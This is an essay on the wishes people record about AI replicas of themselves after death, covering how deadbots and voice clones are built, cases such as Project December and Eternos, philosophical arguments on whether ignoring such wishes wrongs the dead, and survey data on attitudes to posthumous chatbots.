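# Instructions left by the dead about their likeness, data and personas, and how AI systems should honor them

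## Instructions left by the dead and the AI systems they concern

A standing instruction is a wish that a person records while alive to govern what others do after the person's death. Wills and funeral directions are the familiar kinds. A newer kind has become possible over the past decade or so, because software can now imitate dead people from the messages, photographs and recordings they left behind. Some people want to prevent such imitation, while others want to allow it or set rules for how the imitation behaves.

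In a typical case, a woman writes a letter to keep with her will, saying that nobody may make an AI version of her. She dies two years later, and her partner has ten years of her text messages on his phone. One evening he pays a chatbot service a few dollars, uploads the messages, and within an hour is texting with something that writes the way she did. He may never have opened the letter, or he may have read it and thought she meant only the talking videos that had upset her. The company doesn't know about the letter because its sign-up form had no question about one.

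The woman is invented, but services like this exist. Grieshaber and Hadero (2024), in *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives*, describe Project December, a website where a customer fills in a questionnaire about someone and pays $10 for a text conversation with a chatbot based on the answers. For *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) read the public pages of 93 services (memorial sites, chatbots of the dead, pet memorials, companion characters, voice cloning) and found that 53 relied on the uploader's claims about the person represented.

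### What an instruction can cover

The woman's sentence is vaguer than it looks, because an "AI version" can draw on her likeness, her data or her persona. Her likeness is her recognizable face, body, voice or name. Her data, or digital remains, are the messages, files, recordings and accounts she leaves behind. Her persona is her manner of speaking, memories and opinions as an AI system imitates them. Her partner used her data to produce a persona, and he used her likeness only if he gave the chatbot her name. If she had instead written that nobody may copy her face or voice, he could have built the same chatbot without breaking her rule.

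Instructions also differ in whether they forbid something, permit it, permit it on conditions, or require someone to do it. The examples below are made up but realistic.

| | Likeness | Data | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | "Nobody may clone my voice." | "Nobody may feed my emails to an AI system." | "No chatbot may pose as me." |
| Permit | "My children may animate my photographs." | "My sister may use my letters as she likes." | "My husband may build a chatbot of me if he wants one." |
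| Permit on conditions | "A copy of my voice may read my own books aloud, nothing else." | "Historians may search my diaries once my mother has died." | "A chatbot for the family only, and for one year." |
| Order | "Play my recorded greeting at the funeral." | "Delete my message archive within a month." | "Keep the chatbot I built running for my grandchildren." |

The forms of instruction put different burdens on the living. Obeying a ban takes no effort, though somebody has to notice when a person breaks it. A permission doesn't require them to do anything. With a condition, someone has to be able to tell, possibly decades later, whether it has been met. Someone has to carry out an order and often pay for it, since a chatbot that runs on a company's computers stops when the payments stop.

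An instruction can be addressed to the executor, family and friends, the provider, or the AI system itself. The executor, who carries out the will and manages the estate, is the traditional choice and can close accounts and write to companies. But the executor cannot take back the messages on the partner's phone, so family and friends are the more important audience for a ban like this one. Only the provider, the company that runs the AI system or holds the account, can block an upload or delete a finished chatbot. Addressing the AI system itself is a new option. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) gives the example of a creator who sets a rule that the system must not tell a spouse about an affair. Such a rule works only in a system that the dead person, or someone loyal to them, has configured, and it does not carry over to another chatbot that a stranger sets up from the same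 data.

Whether any of these addressees wrongs the woman by ignoring her, and whether a court would make them listen, are separate questions.

### Making a deadbot or a voice replica

A deadbot, also called a griefbot, is an AI system that converses or acts in the persona of someone who has died. According to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, making one starts with collecting emails, photos and voice recordings, which most people now leave in large quantities without intending them for this use.

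A deadbot that communicates in writing runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. The model can continue almost any text in a matching style, so the builder has to steer it towards one person's. The quickest way is to write a short description of the person, paste in some of their messages, and let the model continue in the same manner. This leaves the model itself unchanged and can take an evening. A slower way is to train a model further on the person's own writing, as the engineer Eugenia Kuyda did with the texts of her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in an accident. A third approach keeps the person's archive in a searchable store. Each time a user asks something, software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its reply.

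To recreate a voice, which is a separate process, the builder gathers recordings of the person speaking. Software extracts the voice's distinctive features and can then read out any text in that voice. The result is a digital replica, a computer-generated imitation of a real person's voice or appearance that is realistic enough to pass for that person. Special recording sessions help but are not necessary. Film News' *Rebecca Gayheart reveals Eric Dane became emotional hearing restored voice* reports that the actor Eric Dane, who died of the nerve disease ALS, worked with the company ElevenLabs in his final weeks on a synthetic voice built from his past recordings. Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe (2026), in *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets technical standards for online identity, warn that a very short clip can be enough. Spitale and Germani (2025) report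 in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that Chinese start-ups turn a single uploaded photo into a moving, speaking avatar for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

A deadbot that speaks combines these parts. One program turns the user's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and the voice replica reads it aloud, perhaps with an animated face.

### Playback, retrieval and generation

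Two deadbots can look alike on the screen and do very different things with the dead person's words.

Some systems only play back recordings. The Californian company StoryFile films people answering questions while they are alive, and its software picks the clip that best fits a visitor's question. Others retrieve text. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a chatbot of his late father, Fred, that answers only with exact quotations from Fred's letters and other papers, although he did not write those passages to answer the user's questions. Generative systems compose sentences that the person never wrote or spoke.

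James Vlahos's Dadbot, made with his dying father's help, belongs mostly with the first two. Shi and DiFranzo recount that Vlahos recorded about twelve hour-long interviews, which came to about 200 pages of transcript, and used scripted branches to link users' questions to stories, jokes, songs and audio clips. Sometimes the Dadbot had no good answer, and they count that in its favor because the user could see where the recorded material ended; a fluent generative system fills the gap with something plausible.

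The difference between replaying or retrieving a person's words and generating new ones matters for instructions. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be content for their family to read their diary after their death but still object to an AI system using it to generate new statements in their name. Permission for playback or retrieval is, on its face, permission to hear what the person did say. Permission for generation is closer to letting someone else speak for them, using a statistical model whose output nobody can fully predict.

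These categories overlap in practice. A cloned voice can read a real letter, so that the words are authentic and the sound is not, and a system that retrieves a real passage may then paraphrase it. Even with an "AI-generated" label, the user cannot tell whether a given sentence repeats a recording or invents a likely reply. Shi and DiFranzo tried to classify 93 services using documents the companies had published. They classed 45 as limited to scripts or recordings and four as tied to identifiable sources. For the remaining 44, the relation between source and output was unclear or undocumented. The count of 45 probably makes the field look more clearly divided than it is, because the sample includes 24 static memorial sites, which have little to generate. The researchers also did not test what the systems produce.

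### Generative ghosts

Morris, of Google DeepMind, and Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, coined "generative ghost" for the far end of this range. They define it as an agentic, AI-powered representation of a deceased individual. Because it is agentic, a generative ghost can produce new content in character, such as answers about an election held after the person's death, and carry out tasks with little supervision. In their examples, a dead author's ghost keeps writing novels in the author's style and earns money for the heirs, and another ghost helps settle a dispute over the meaning of its creator's will. They also ask whether a ghost might manage a trust.

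Someone may make their own ghost as part of planning for death, which Morris and Brubaker call a first-party ghost. Relatives, employers or strangers may make a third-party ghost, with or without authority from the dead person, such as through a will. A ghost can also come about without anyone planning it, which seems the easiest case to overlook. For example, a professional might set up an agent to answer her less important email in her own manner, and the agent might keep answering after she dies. Nobody decided to create a ghost, so nobody had occasion to ask what she wanted, and an instruction about *making* an AI version after death would not cover this agent.

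Their paper also works as a checklist for anyone writing conditions. The conditions can cover whether the ghost should speak as the person or about them in the third person, and whether it should stay as the person was at death or take in later news and change. They can also cover whether there may be several ghosts, such as one for family and another for colleagues, and whether a ghost may do paid work. A parent who would be happy for a ghost to tell stories to grandchildren has not agreed to one that signs contracts, and the word "chatbot" in a letter from 2020 fits the first use much better than the second.

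The framework is both a description and a forecast. Morris and Brubaker built it from press reports, company descriptions and their own expertise, and did not test it on users. The idea of a ghost that acts has a precedent in LivesOn, a now-defunct service that promised in 2013 to keep tweeting in a dead user's style, but the best-documented cases are of systems that talk.

### Michael Bommer and Joshua Barbeau

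Michael Bommer, a start-up entrepreneur living near Berlin, was 61 and dying of colon cancer when he helped to build his own replica. His wife, Anett, had told him that she would miss being able to ask him things. He became the first client of Eternos, a company run by his friend Robert LoCascio that offered AI replicas as a legacy. Grieshaber and Hadero report that a client records 300 phrases, which two days of computing turn into a synthetic voice. In an interview that WKAR (2024) carried, Bommer said he also recorded 150 stories about his life, including what he would recommend to his children and grandchildren. The replies came from Eternos's own model combined with language models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, so the system could answer questions that he had never recorded an answer to. In its announcement, *Terminally Ill Man Will Leave Behind an AI Powered Talisman* (2024), Eternos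 promised that people could even use it to "generate new ideas". Setting up such a voice cost $15,000, and LoCascio said that the legal rights belong to the person and can pass to the family. Bommer clearly consented to the replica, but it is less clear how far his consent reached, for instance whether the company could later replace the underlying models. He also could not consent on Anett's behalf, and she was unsure she would use the replica at all. Eternos has since changed its name and its business. According to The American Bazaar, LoCascio found that most people who were interested were not preparing for death.

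Jessica Pereira died of a rare liver disease in 2012, at 23. In September 2020 her fiancé, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, paid US$5 for a Project December account and supplied her old texts and Facebook messages, as Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) recounts. From these and a short description of her, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote new messages in her manner. IFLScience explains that users bought time with credits and that the site deliberately corrupted a bot's output more and more until the time ran out. Barbeau found comfort in the bot and felt he had said goodbye. OpenAI cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent. Shi and DiFranzo found nothing in the public record to show that Pereira had authorized the simulation, and no formal objection from anyone else.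 She died eight years before he made it, so it would be odd to expect an instruction from her. Barbeau was probably as well placed as anyone to judge whether the messages sounded like her, but that is not evidence that she would have agreed.

### From the letter to the machine

Bommer's wishes were in line with the project, and Pereira left none that anyone has reported. The woman with the letter has a harder case because she wants to stop something. Her letter has to get through a series of steps to have any effect, and a failure at one of them can defeat it.

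1. She records the wish, in words that others can recognize as hers and that reach a chatbot made only of text.
2. Somebody keeps the letter where people will look for it, and soon enough. A letter that turns up after probate comes months after the upload.
3. Somebody establishes that she has died. Flanagan and colleagues recommend delegated powers over accounts that activate only after a verified death, with a check on the death certificate, since otherwise a false report could set them off.
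4. The instruction reaches a person or company with the power to act on it: the partner before he uploads, or else the provider.
5. The provider connects the instruction with the right material. What the partner uploaded may be a file of messages from a contact saved under a pet name, with nothing in it to identify a particular dead woman.
6. Somebody decides what she meant, and in particular whether a text chatbot counts as an "AI version".
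7. Somebody weighs her wish against other claims, including her partner's grief and whatever the law requires.
8. The provider carries out the result. For a ban, that means refusing the upload or deleting the chatbot. For a conditional permission, it means building the conditions into the system, which is more work.
9. The result lasts. Companies replace their models, change owners and go bankrupt, and the partner still has the messages and can take them to another service tomorrow. Flanagan and colleagues want a log of every action taken under delegated authority, and a means of revoking that authority that works across borders. Neither would help against a second service that had never heard of the letter.

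## Whether ignoring the wishes of the dead wrongs them

Following the letter would take the executor and the provider some work, and it would deny the partner a conversation he badly wants. The woman will never find out whether they followed it. If ignoring her letter does nothing to her, only the living are left to consider.

Philosophers distinguish harming someone, which is roughly making things go worse for them, from wronging them, which is treating them in a way they could justly complain about. A thief can wrong his victim even if the theft happens to leave the victim better off, as Hauskeller (2017) points out in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, Heathwood (2026) has the impression that most people deny that anything can harm the dead. There is less resistance to the idea that we can wrong them, by slandering them or breaking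 a deathbed promise.

To compare the accounts, suppose the partner finds the letter, understands that it covers text chatbots, and makes one anyway. He talks to it for a few months, deletes it and tells no one. The company keeps nothing. No relative gets upset, no stranger mistakes the chatbot for the woman, and nobody loses confidence in letters like hers. This case is more realistic than many thought experiments about the dead, because few acts are more private than a text chat on a phone.

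### The argument from harm

The best-known argument that he wrongs her goes through harm:

1. Some of a person's interests can succeed or fail without her ever experiencing the result.
2. Some of those interests concern events after her death.
3. An event that defeats such an interest harms the person who once lived.
4. If an act would harm someone, that is a reason not to do it.

If all four claims hold, the partner has a reason to leave the chatbot unmade, though other reasons might outweigh it.

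In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argued that people can be harmed by things they never find out about. Otherwise, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never knew, and an executor who ignored a will would do its author no injury. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad.

In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which means that the thing wanted actually happens, from its satisfaction, the pleasant feeling that usually comes with believing it has happened. Either can occur without the other. Feinberg argued that people are after fulfilment, because the feeling depends on caring whether the thing is real. He imagined a man who spends thirty years building up an institution. In one version, it collapses a month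 before he dies, and his friends hide the news. In another, it starts to fail a month after his death. He never learns of the collapse in either version. Most people would say the collapse harmed him in the first version, and Feinberg saw no relevant difference in the second.

Ernest Partridge agreed that the dead are like living people who are deceived, but concluded that neither group is harmed by events that never affect them. He suggested that we feel otherwise because we know about the libel or betrayal and can't quite keep that knowledge out of our picture of the victim's life. James Stacey Taylor reaches a similar result by defending hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain are ultimately good or bad for anyone. On his view, neither the secret deadbot nor a public one would harm the woman.

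A hedonist must therefore say that the man with false friends has lost nothing, and that people would lose nothing by spending their lives in Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which gives them the experience of writing a great novel while they float in a tank. Many people find these conclusions harder to accept than the idea of unfelt harm. Even Walter Ott, who denies that we have duties to the dead, grants in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* (2012) that a fatal infection harms someone whom a bus kills before any symptoms appear. But an infection changes the body and a secret libel doesn't, so his concession doesn't establish everything Feinberg needs. The claim that harm can go unfelt is plausible, but its opponents can consistently reject it.

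### Which wishes count

Not every defeated wish harms the person who had it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never finds out. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

One repair is to count only wishes about one's own life. Another is to count only aims, meaning things a person has acted to bring about. Mark Overvold went further, counting only wishes for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time, which rules out posthumous harm altogether. Heathwood concludes from this that philosophers can't simply settle on the right theory of well-being and then apply it to the dead, because their views about the dead help determine which theory they choose.

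The woman's wish passes both milder tests because it concerns her own words and she wrote it down and put it with her will. A wish that nobody should make a deadbot of anyone would be closer to Parfit's case, unless she had spent years campaigning for a ban. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, makes this allowance for a person who works to save Venice. Because she devoted her life to it, the city's later fate can affect how well her life went. A passing remark at dinner that chatbots of the dead are creepy would count for much less.

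Feinberg also noticed that nothing that happens after a person's death can fulfil their wish for their own enjoyment, achievement or self-respect. But a wish to stand in a certain relation to other people, such as keeping their esteem, can still succeed or fail. So it matters why the woman forbade the chatbot, and her one-line instruction doesn't include a reason. If she only hated the thought of having to read its messages, that reason no longer applies. Her reason still applies if she didn't want her partner to find comfort in sentences she never wrote, or didn't want their private jokes on a company's computers.

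### Who suffers the harm, and when

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. By the same reasoning, nothing that happens after death, including what a chatbot does, can harm the person who died. George Pitcher, whom Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*, called the dead "so much dust" and asked how anyone can wrong dust, before trying to solve the puzzle.

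He answered in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the living person she used to be. Hauskeller retells his main example. The philosopher George Berkeley had a son, William, who died at 14. Suppose that an inherited condition made this early death inevitable. Then Berkeley, who loved his son, already suffered the misfortune of having a child who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it. This would be true of the living Berkeley even if he had died before the boy. In the same way, the partner's act doesn't affect the woman now, but it makes it true that, when she wrote her letter, her wish was going to go unfulfilled.

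Feinberg came to accept this answer. In 1977 he had held that the interests themselves were harmed. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he objected that this made each interest "a little person in its own right", and he named the once-living person as the victim instead.

Critics suspect that Pitcher's view relies on backward causation. In an example from Heathwood, a smoker named Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she lights another, which makes it the case that the earlier one wasn't her last but doesn't alter the earlier cigarette. Whether that cigarette was her last depended on what happened later, just as whether a wish about the future comes true does. Luper, in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, accepts that some events after death harm people while they were alive, but denies that this involves backward causation.

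Taylor agrees that cases like Mia's are unproblematic but asks why *harm* should work in the same way. Heathwood replies that if having a doomed wish is bad for a person when she has it, then whatever dooms the wish also makes it true that she was badly off in that respect. This seems right, but it depends on the premise that having a doomed wish is bad for a person when she has it. Someone who thinks that harm must involve a change for the worse in a person's body or mind will reject that premise.

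Joan Callahan objected that if the harm falls within the woman's lifetime, the partner would seem to be guilty before he had done anything. Raymond Belliotti replies that the partner can become blameworthy when he acts, even if the harm came earlier. Hauskeller objects more generally that the verdict on a life might never settle, which looks absurd. Suppose that someone destroys a writer's masterpiece after the writer's death, so that his life turns out a failure. Two hundred years later a copy surfaces and his life becomes a success, until the world forgets him and it fails again. Pitcher's defenders can answer that the facts were fixed all along and only our knowledge of them changes, but Hauskeller thinks the future is open, and on that view there was no such fact while the writer lived. Heathwood allows that a defender could accept an open future and say that a wish becomes defeated only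 when the event happens, though he grants that this version may have serious problems of its own.

Nagel preferred not to assign dates to posthumous harms. Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, he notes, "But when?" Being betrayed may likewise be a relation between a person and events elsewhere that holds at no particular time. But other harms do seem to have dates. A headache is plainly bad for someone while it lasts, and a secret insult to a living person seems bad for her when somebody utters it. If only posthumous harms lack a date, the exception looks ad hoc.

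### How much the harm weighs

The partner might accept all this and still ask why a harm in her past should matter to him now. When Richard Brandt's son was young, he wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when he turns fifty, hardly anyone would think that he loses something by staying home, and the dead no longer want anything either.

A defender can reply that most wishes are conditional on our still having them. If I want a walk this evening, I want it only if I still feel like one then. Nobody puts that condition on a wish about her own remains, and it would make the woman's letter pointless. But a stubborn six-year-old might want the ride whatever he thinks at fifty, and still nobody would feel bound by his wish. Some philosophers therefore concede that skipping the ride harms the boy, but they place the harm in the past, where we may discount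 it. Most people, for example, would rather have had ten hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. If the same discount covered the dead, ignoring their wishes would harm them, but nobody would have any reason to care. Heathwood doubts that the discount extends to the dead, because other people needn't share a patient's relief that his pain is over, and an unfulfilled wish is not a pain.

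The harm to the woman is probably slight unless privacy or truthfulness was central to her life, and her partner's grief might outweigh it. Scarre compares King Priam of Troy, imagined as dying content while the Greek fleet is still at sea, with an invented painter, "Vin Gough", who dies in misery and later becomes famous. We pity Priam because everything he built is about to burn, but few of us think that fame improved the painter's life. Scarre explains that well-being includes both how a life feels and whether its projects succeed, and that misery dominates the painter's story while the ruin of his life's work dominates Priam's. The woman is a little like Priam, but he lost everything he had lived for, while she lost one wish that took a few minutes to write down.

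This account also suggests that the duty lasts only as far into the future as the person's own concern reached. Scarre thinks the fall of Troy would have been less bad for Priam if it had happened a century after his death, because he is unlikely to have cared as much about it, while a poet who longs for immortality may care more about the next two thousand years than the next two hundred. The woman presumably minded a great deal about her partner and friends, and less about a museum visitor in 2150.

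David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) defends the whole argument at book length. The University of Colorado Boulder, where he teaches, summarizes it in three claims: an act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting her experience, frustrating her desires is one way of doing so, and therefore an act can also wrongfully harm her after her death. Chan's review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, stresses that for Boonin, frustrating such wishes both makes people's lives worse and wrongs them. But his thesis, which Timmerman (2022) quotes in *David Boonin*, is that such posthumous harm is *possible*, so someone who accepts it still has to ask whether this partner, given this letter, commits it.

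### Practice, promise and respect

We may not need posthumous harm to explain why the partner should leave her messages alone. Heathwood lists other possible explanations, such as a broken promise, a violated right, or the act going against her wishes. If one of these is enough, our sense that he does wrong is no longer evidence that he harms her.

Partridge denied that the dead have interests but still thought it wrong to void their wills. His example was Alfred Nobel, who left money for prizes because he expected later generations to carry out his will. On his view, Nobel would have lost nothing if his family had spent the money on hospitals instead. But people who void wills because the writer is past caring undermine their own hope that anyone will honor theirs, and if the habit spread, few would make such plans. On this account, the duty is as strong as the practice is useful, and it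 fades when a breach would no longer worry anyone. Overturning a will from last year would alarm people more than overturning one from 1700. People have relied on wills for centuries but hardly at all on letters about chatbots, so for now this argument gives the woman little protection.

The secret deadbot is a difficult case for Partridge because only the partner's own confidence in the practice could drop. A defender can reply that the useful rule has no exception for secret breaches. The woman wrote her letter with someone like him in mind, alone with her messages, and a practice that allowed secret breaches would do almost nothing for her. This is a good reason for people to want such a rule, but a weaker reason for a man to obey it when breaking it harms nobody. The practice argument applies in full to a provider, because its handling of such letters affects many customers and will probably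 become known.

Suppose a dying woman had asked her partner never to do this, and he had agreed. Nagel called a broken deathbed promise "an injury to the dead man". Hauskeller, who denies that the dead can be harmed, still thinks the partner would wrong her. He compares harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there, and wronging someone to remembering them, which we can do when they are gone. Secrecy makes no difference, because the partner would still be breaking his promise.

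*The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes Partridge's objection, "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Taylor similarly allows that the act may be wrong in a way that refers to the dead without wronging *them*. Scarre answers both as Pitcher would, by pointing to the woman who was alive when her partner gave her his word. If that works, a promise is the strongest ground for a duty to the dead, but also the narrowest. It binds the partner but not her sister, or a chatbot company that never dealt with her. A company that sold her a replica during her lifetime, on agreed terms, would be bound too. The duty doesn't weaken with the years, and nobody can now release the partner from it, because only she could have done so.

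**Respect for the person who was.** On this account her refusal counts because it was hers to make, whether or not defying it leaves her worse off. Scarre's discussion of archaeology illustrates this. Some peoples believed that disturbing a grave injures the spirit of the dead. Even if there is no spirit to injure, an archaeologist who digs up their graves against their wishes can still wrong them. Likewise, if the woman forbade a chatbot because she believed it would trap part of her soul, her partner could be sure she was mistaken and still owe it to her to comply.

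If the duty to the dead is one of respect, the secret deadbot clearly violates it, because he has overruled her on a matter that was hers to decide, and hiding it doesn't change that. The strength of the duty depends on how much was hers to decide. She could not forbid him to reread her messages or imagine her replies, and half of the conversation on his phone is his own writing. Her claim is strongest where he uses her words to produce something that speaks as her. Scarre argues in *Speaking of the Dead* that the passage of time does not reduce the consideration we owe the dead, so lying about Cleopatra is no better than lying about Princess Diana. But Scarre is writing about reputation, and a right to be spoken of truthfully may well last longer than a right to control what others do with one's messages.

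The Epicurean challenge applies to rights too, because a right also seems to need a holder. Pitcher's reply is available again, but anyone who finds it hopeless for harm has reason to doubt it for rights. Respect is still the better explanation of what is wrong in the secret case, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether her life went worse.

### Words she never wrote

A generative deadbot also attributes to her sentences she never wrote. This looks like a separate wrong from going against her wish, because either can happen without the other. If he had built a system that only retrieved exact quotations from her letters, he would have broken a ban on any AI version of her without attributing to her anything she hadn't written. And if she had gladly agreed to a chatbot, it might still tell him, falsely, that she had forgiven him for an affair.

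Philosophers have discussed cases close to this. Feinberg imagined an enemy who forges documents after his death to prove him an adulterer and a plagiarist. Nagel imagined the world coming to believe that a dead man's brother wrote his books, which takes a person's words away instead of adding to them. Williams (2018), reviewing Herzog's book *Defaming the Dead*, retells a case in which siblings publish an obituary accusing their mother of torturing everyone she met, and asks whether they wronged *her* if the charge were false. Kant, whom Heathwood quotes, thought that someone who tells an evil lie about him a hundred years from now "injures me right now". He had no objection to well-founded accusations against the dead, so on his view, quoting something unflattering that a dead person really said doesn't wrong them in this way, though it may still violate their privacy.

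In all these cases, somebody ends up believing something false. The partner knows he is talking to software, so he may have no false belief at first. But Spitale and Germani warn that users can start to treat a program's replies as if they carried the person's authority, and after three months of gentle answers he may remember a gentler woman than the one he lived with. Labels give only limited protection against this. Peter Shaffer's *Amadeus*, which Scarre discusses, was openly a play, yet its jealous murderer is probably the only Antonio Salieri that many theatergoers know. The invention need not be unkind to matter, because someone who wanted her partner to love her as she was has something to lose if he comes to love an improved version.

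A well-intended use of a dead person's likeness may still wrong them. In 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, killed in a road-rage incident in Arizona, had an AI avatar of him speak words of forgiveness at the sentencing of the man who shot him. Spitale and Germani report that the judge said he loved it. Perhaps Pelkey would have forgiven the man, but he had not done so. Even an accurate guess about what he would have said credits him with an act that was his to perform or withhold. This seems to be the core of the wrong, and it explains why a relative who said "I think he would have forgiven you" would not have committed it.

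Whether a person can waive this protection is less clear. Scarre holds that slander does not wrong a dead person who made clear in life that he didn't care what people would say about him, which suggests that informed permission for a generative chatbot removes most of the complaint. But Levenbook thinks degrading treatment is bad for people whether or not they mind it. The dispute matters most for what Spitale and Germani, borrowing a term from earlier work, call "puppetry", in which a user prompts the chatbot to say things the person would never have agreed to say. They suggest restricting avatars to the person's recorded words or giving families a veto over the output. Neither measure would address the case of a partner who privately prompts the chatbot to apologize for their last argument and gets an apology.

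## What people say they want and what they put in writing

Philosophers disagree about whether the partner wrongs the woman by ignoring her letter. In surveys, most people treat a wish like hers as close to decisive, and more oppose an AI version of themselves than want one, but very few have put their wishes in writing.

### The Catherine experiment

In August 2023, 222 American adults from online survey panels read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would bring her back as a "virtual android", using her texts, audio and pictures to recreate how she thought and looked. The friends don't know what she would have wanted. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be, from society's point of view, for the friends to go ahead, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). They rated it again assuming Catherine's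 parents agreed. Then they marked whether they would agree to it if they were Catherine, and if they were her parents.

The researcher then told 114 respondents, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to such a use of her data while she was alive, and told the other 108 that she had objected. Everyone then rated the friends' plan again.

| Situation | Against | Neutral | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
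| Catherine's wish unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Wish unknown, parents agree | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| Catherine had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
| Catherine had objected | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Respondent in Catherine's place | 58.6% | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| Respondent in her parents' place | 66.2% | 17.1% | 16.7% |

Three people (2.8 percent) would override Catherine's objection. On the five-point scale, the change in ratings was 2.1 points higher when she had agreed than when she had objected, a very large effect for one sentence of new information.

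Most of that difference comes from Catherine's agreement. When her wish was unknown, 77 percent of respondents already opposed the plan, and her objection raised that only to 89 percent. Her agreement raised approval from 11 percent to 58 percent. Respondents seem to have treated silence much like a refusal. Her parents' permission raised approval about a third as much as her own did, and a quarter of respondents still opposed the plan when she had agreed.

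Some features of the study probably made people more likely to say no. They were told to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", and a virtual android sounds stranger than a text chat. The people asking for it were friends, who have a weaker claim than a widow. The researcher also had no budget for a group that rated the plan twice without learning anything new, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Catherine's yes from that of her no. The comparison with the earlier ratings is only a rough substitute. About a third of respondents failed a comprehension question and were excluded from the sample. The study also used only one story, about a young woman, so nobody rated a case like that of a man who already has ten years of his partner's messages on his phone.

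### The argument for requiring consent

Based on these answers, the researcher tentatively argued for an opt-in rule, under which nobody may digitally resurrect a person who hasn't agreed to it. The alternative is an opt-out rule, which allows it unless the person objected.

In his simple model, *b* is what a person gains from their own resurrection (negative if they dislike the idea) and *e* is the effort of recording a wish. Under opt-in, a person consents only if *b* is greater than *e*. Under opt-out, a person objects only if *b* is below −*e*. Someone who mildly dislikes the idea therefore stays silent under opt-out and may be made into a chatbot anyway, which opt-in prevents. Opt-in also requires fewer people to record a wish if most are opposed. On the survey's figures, at most 28 people in every 100 would need to do so under opt-in, against as many as 59 under opt-out.

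The paperwork point holds up fairly well. With a sample this size, the true share of opponents is probably between 52 and 65 percent, at least for Catherine's story. The point about mild dislike is weaker. The two rules treat people differently only when *b* is between −*e* and *e*, and those people are close to indifferent by definition, so whether to resurrect them depends mainly on what their survivors would gain. The researcher replies that survivors who respect the dead person's wishes would gain little from going against them, and that anyone who stood to gain a lot could have compensated the person for agreeing. But few couples negotiate about this before one of them dies, and a bereaved partner might gain a good deal from a chatbot that the dead person would have found only a bit distasteful.

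The model also assumes that people stay silent only because writing instructions is more trouble than it's worth to them. If they have other reasons, people who badly wanted a replica won't get one under an opt-in rule, and people who would have hated the idea will be turned into chatbots under an opt-out rule.

### Other surveys about AI replicas

A Japanese survey of 2,749 adults found far less enthusiasm. Respondents were asked to imagine that internet companies would open dead users' posts and messages to the public, and to tick the uses they would accept. Fewer than 10 percent would let other users browse their data. Between 4 and 5 percent would accept an AI system that answered other people's questions based on their posting history. About 2 percent accepted any of the remaining uses, such as retouching their photos, and parody of their own pictures was the least accepted.

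The Japanese researchers also varied who would get paid. Acceptance was lowest when nobody received anything, higher when the heirs did, and highest when respondents received the money while alive. Even then, only 11 percent of those aged 18 to 29, the most willing group, would accept the AI system.

These numbers probably overstate the opposition. About 85 percent of the sample ticked no use, and the researchers suspected that some respondents couldn't picture the services, since few companies in Japan offered any. The question also concerned an AI system open to the general public, and someone who refused that could easily allow one for their friends, as Catherine's would have been.

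The more recent surveys mostly come from companies, two of which sell wills online and so have an interest in persuading people to plan their digital legacy. In Trust & Will's 2025 survey of Americans, reported in *Expanding the Definition of Legacy*, 47 percent found an AI-generated version of themselves unsettling or unnatural, 16 percent would feel comfortable with one, and 24 percent would consider it if it felt realistic or if their loved ones wanted it. The last answer combines two conditions that an executor would need to separate, because a person who would agree to a replica for her children's sake has not agreed to a realistic one that they don't want.

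The Canadian will company Willful surveyed people in Ontario. According to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*, 76 percent would not want their partner turned into a chatbot after death, and 6 percent would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. They were answering as possible survivors, so the result bears more on who might ignore an instruction than on what the instructions would contain.

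The most favorable figures come from EduBrain, another company, which surveyed 3,000 people across three generations. TechRadar reports that one in three millennials and one in four members of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI, against 10 percent of Generation X. It also reports that 27 percent of Generation Z and 23 percent of millennials would want to immortalize their relatives. Being "preserved" is a more appealing idea than being comfortable with a replica, and the wording may explain much of the gap between these figures and Trust & Will's 16 percent.

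Younger people were more open in nearly all of this research. In Trust & Will's survey, 71 percent of the Silent Generation, the oldest group, disliked the idea, compared with 36 percent of Generation Z. Opposition may fade as older generations die, or people may grow more reluctant as they age. The Japanese researchers point out that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right, because today's old people were already fairly old when the internet became common.

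### Accounts, messages and medical records

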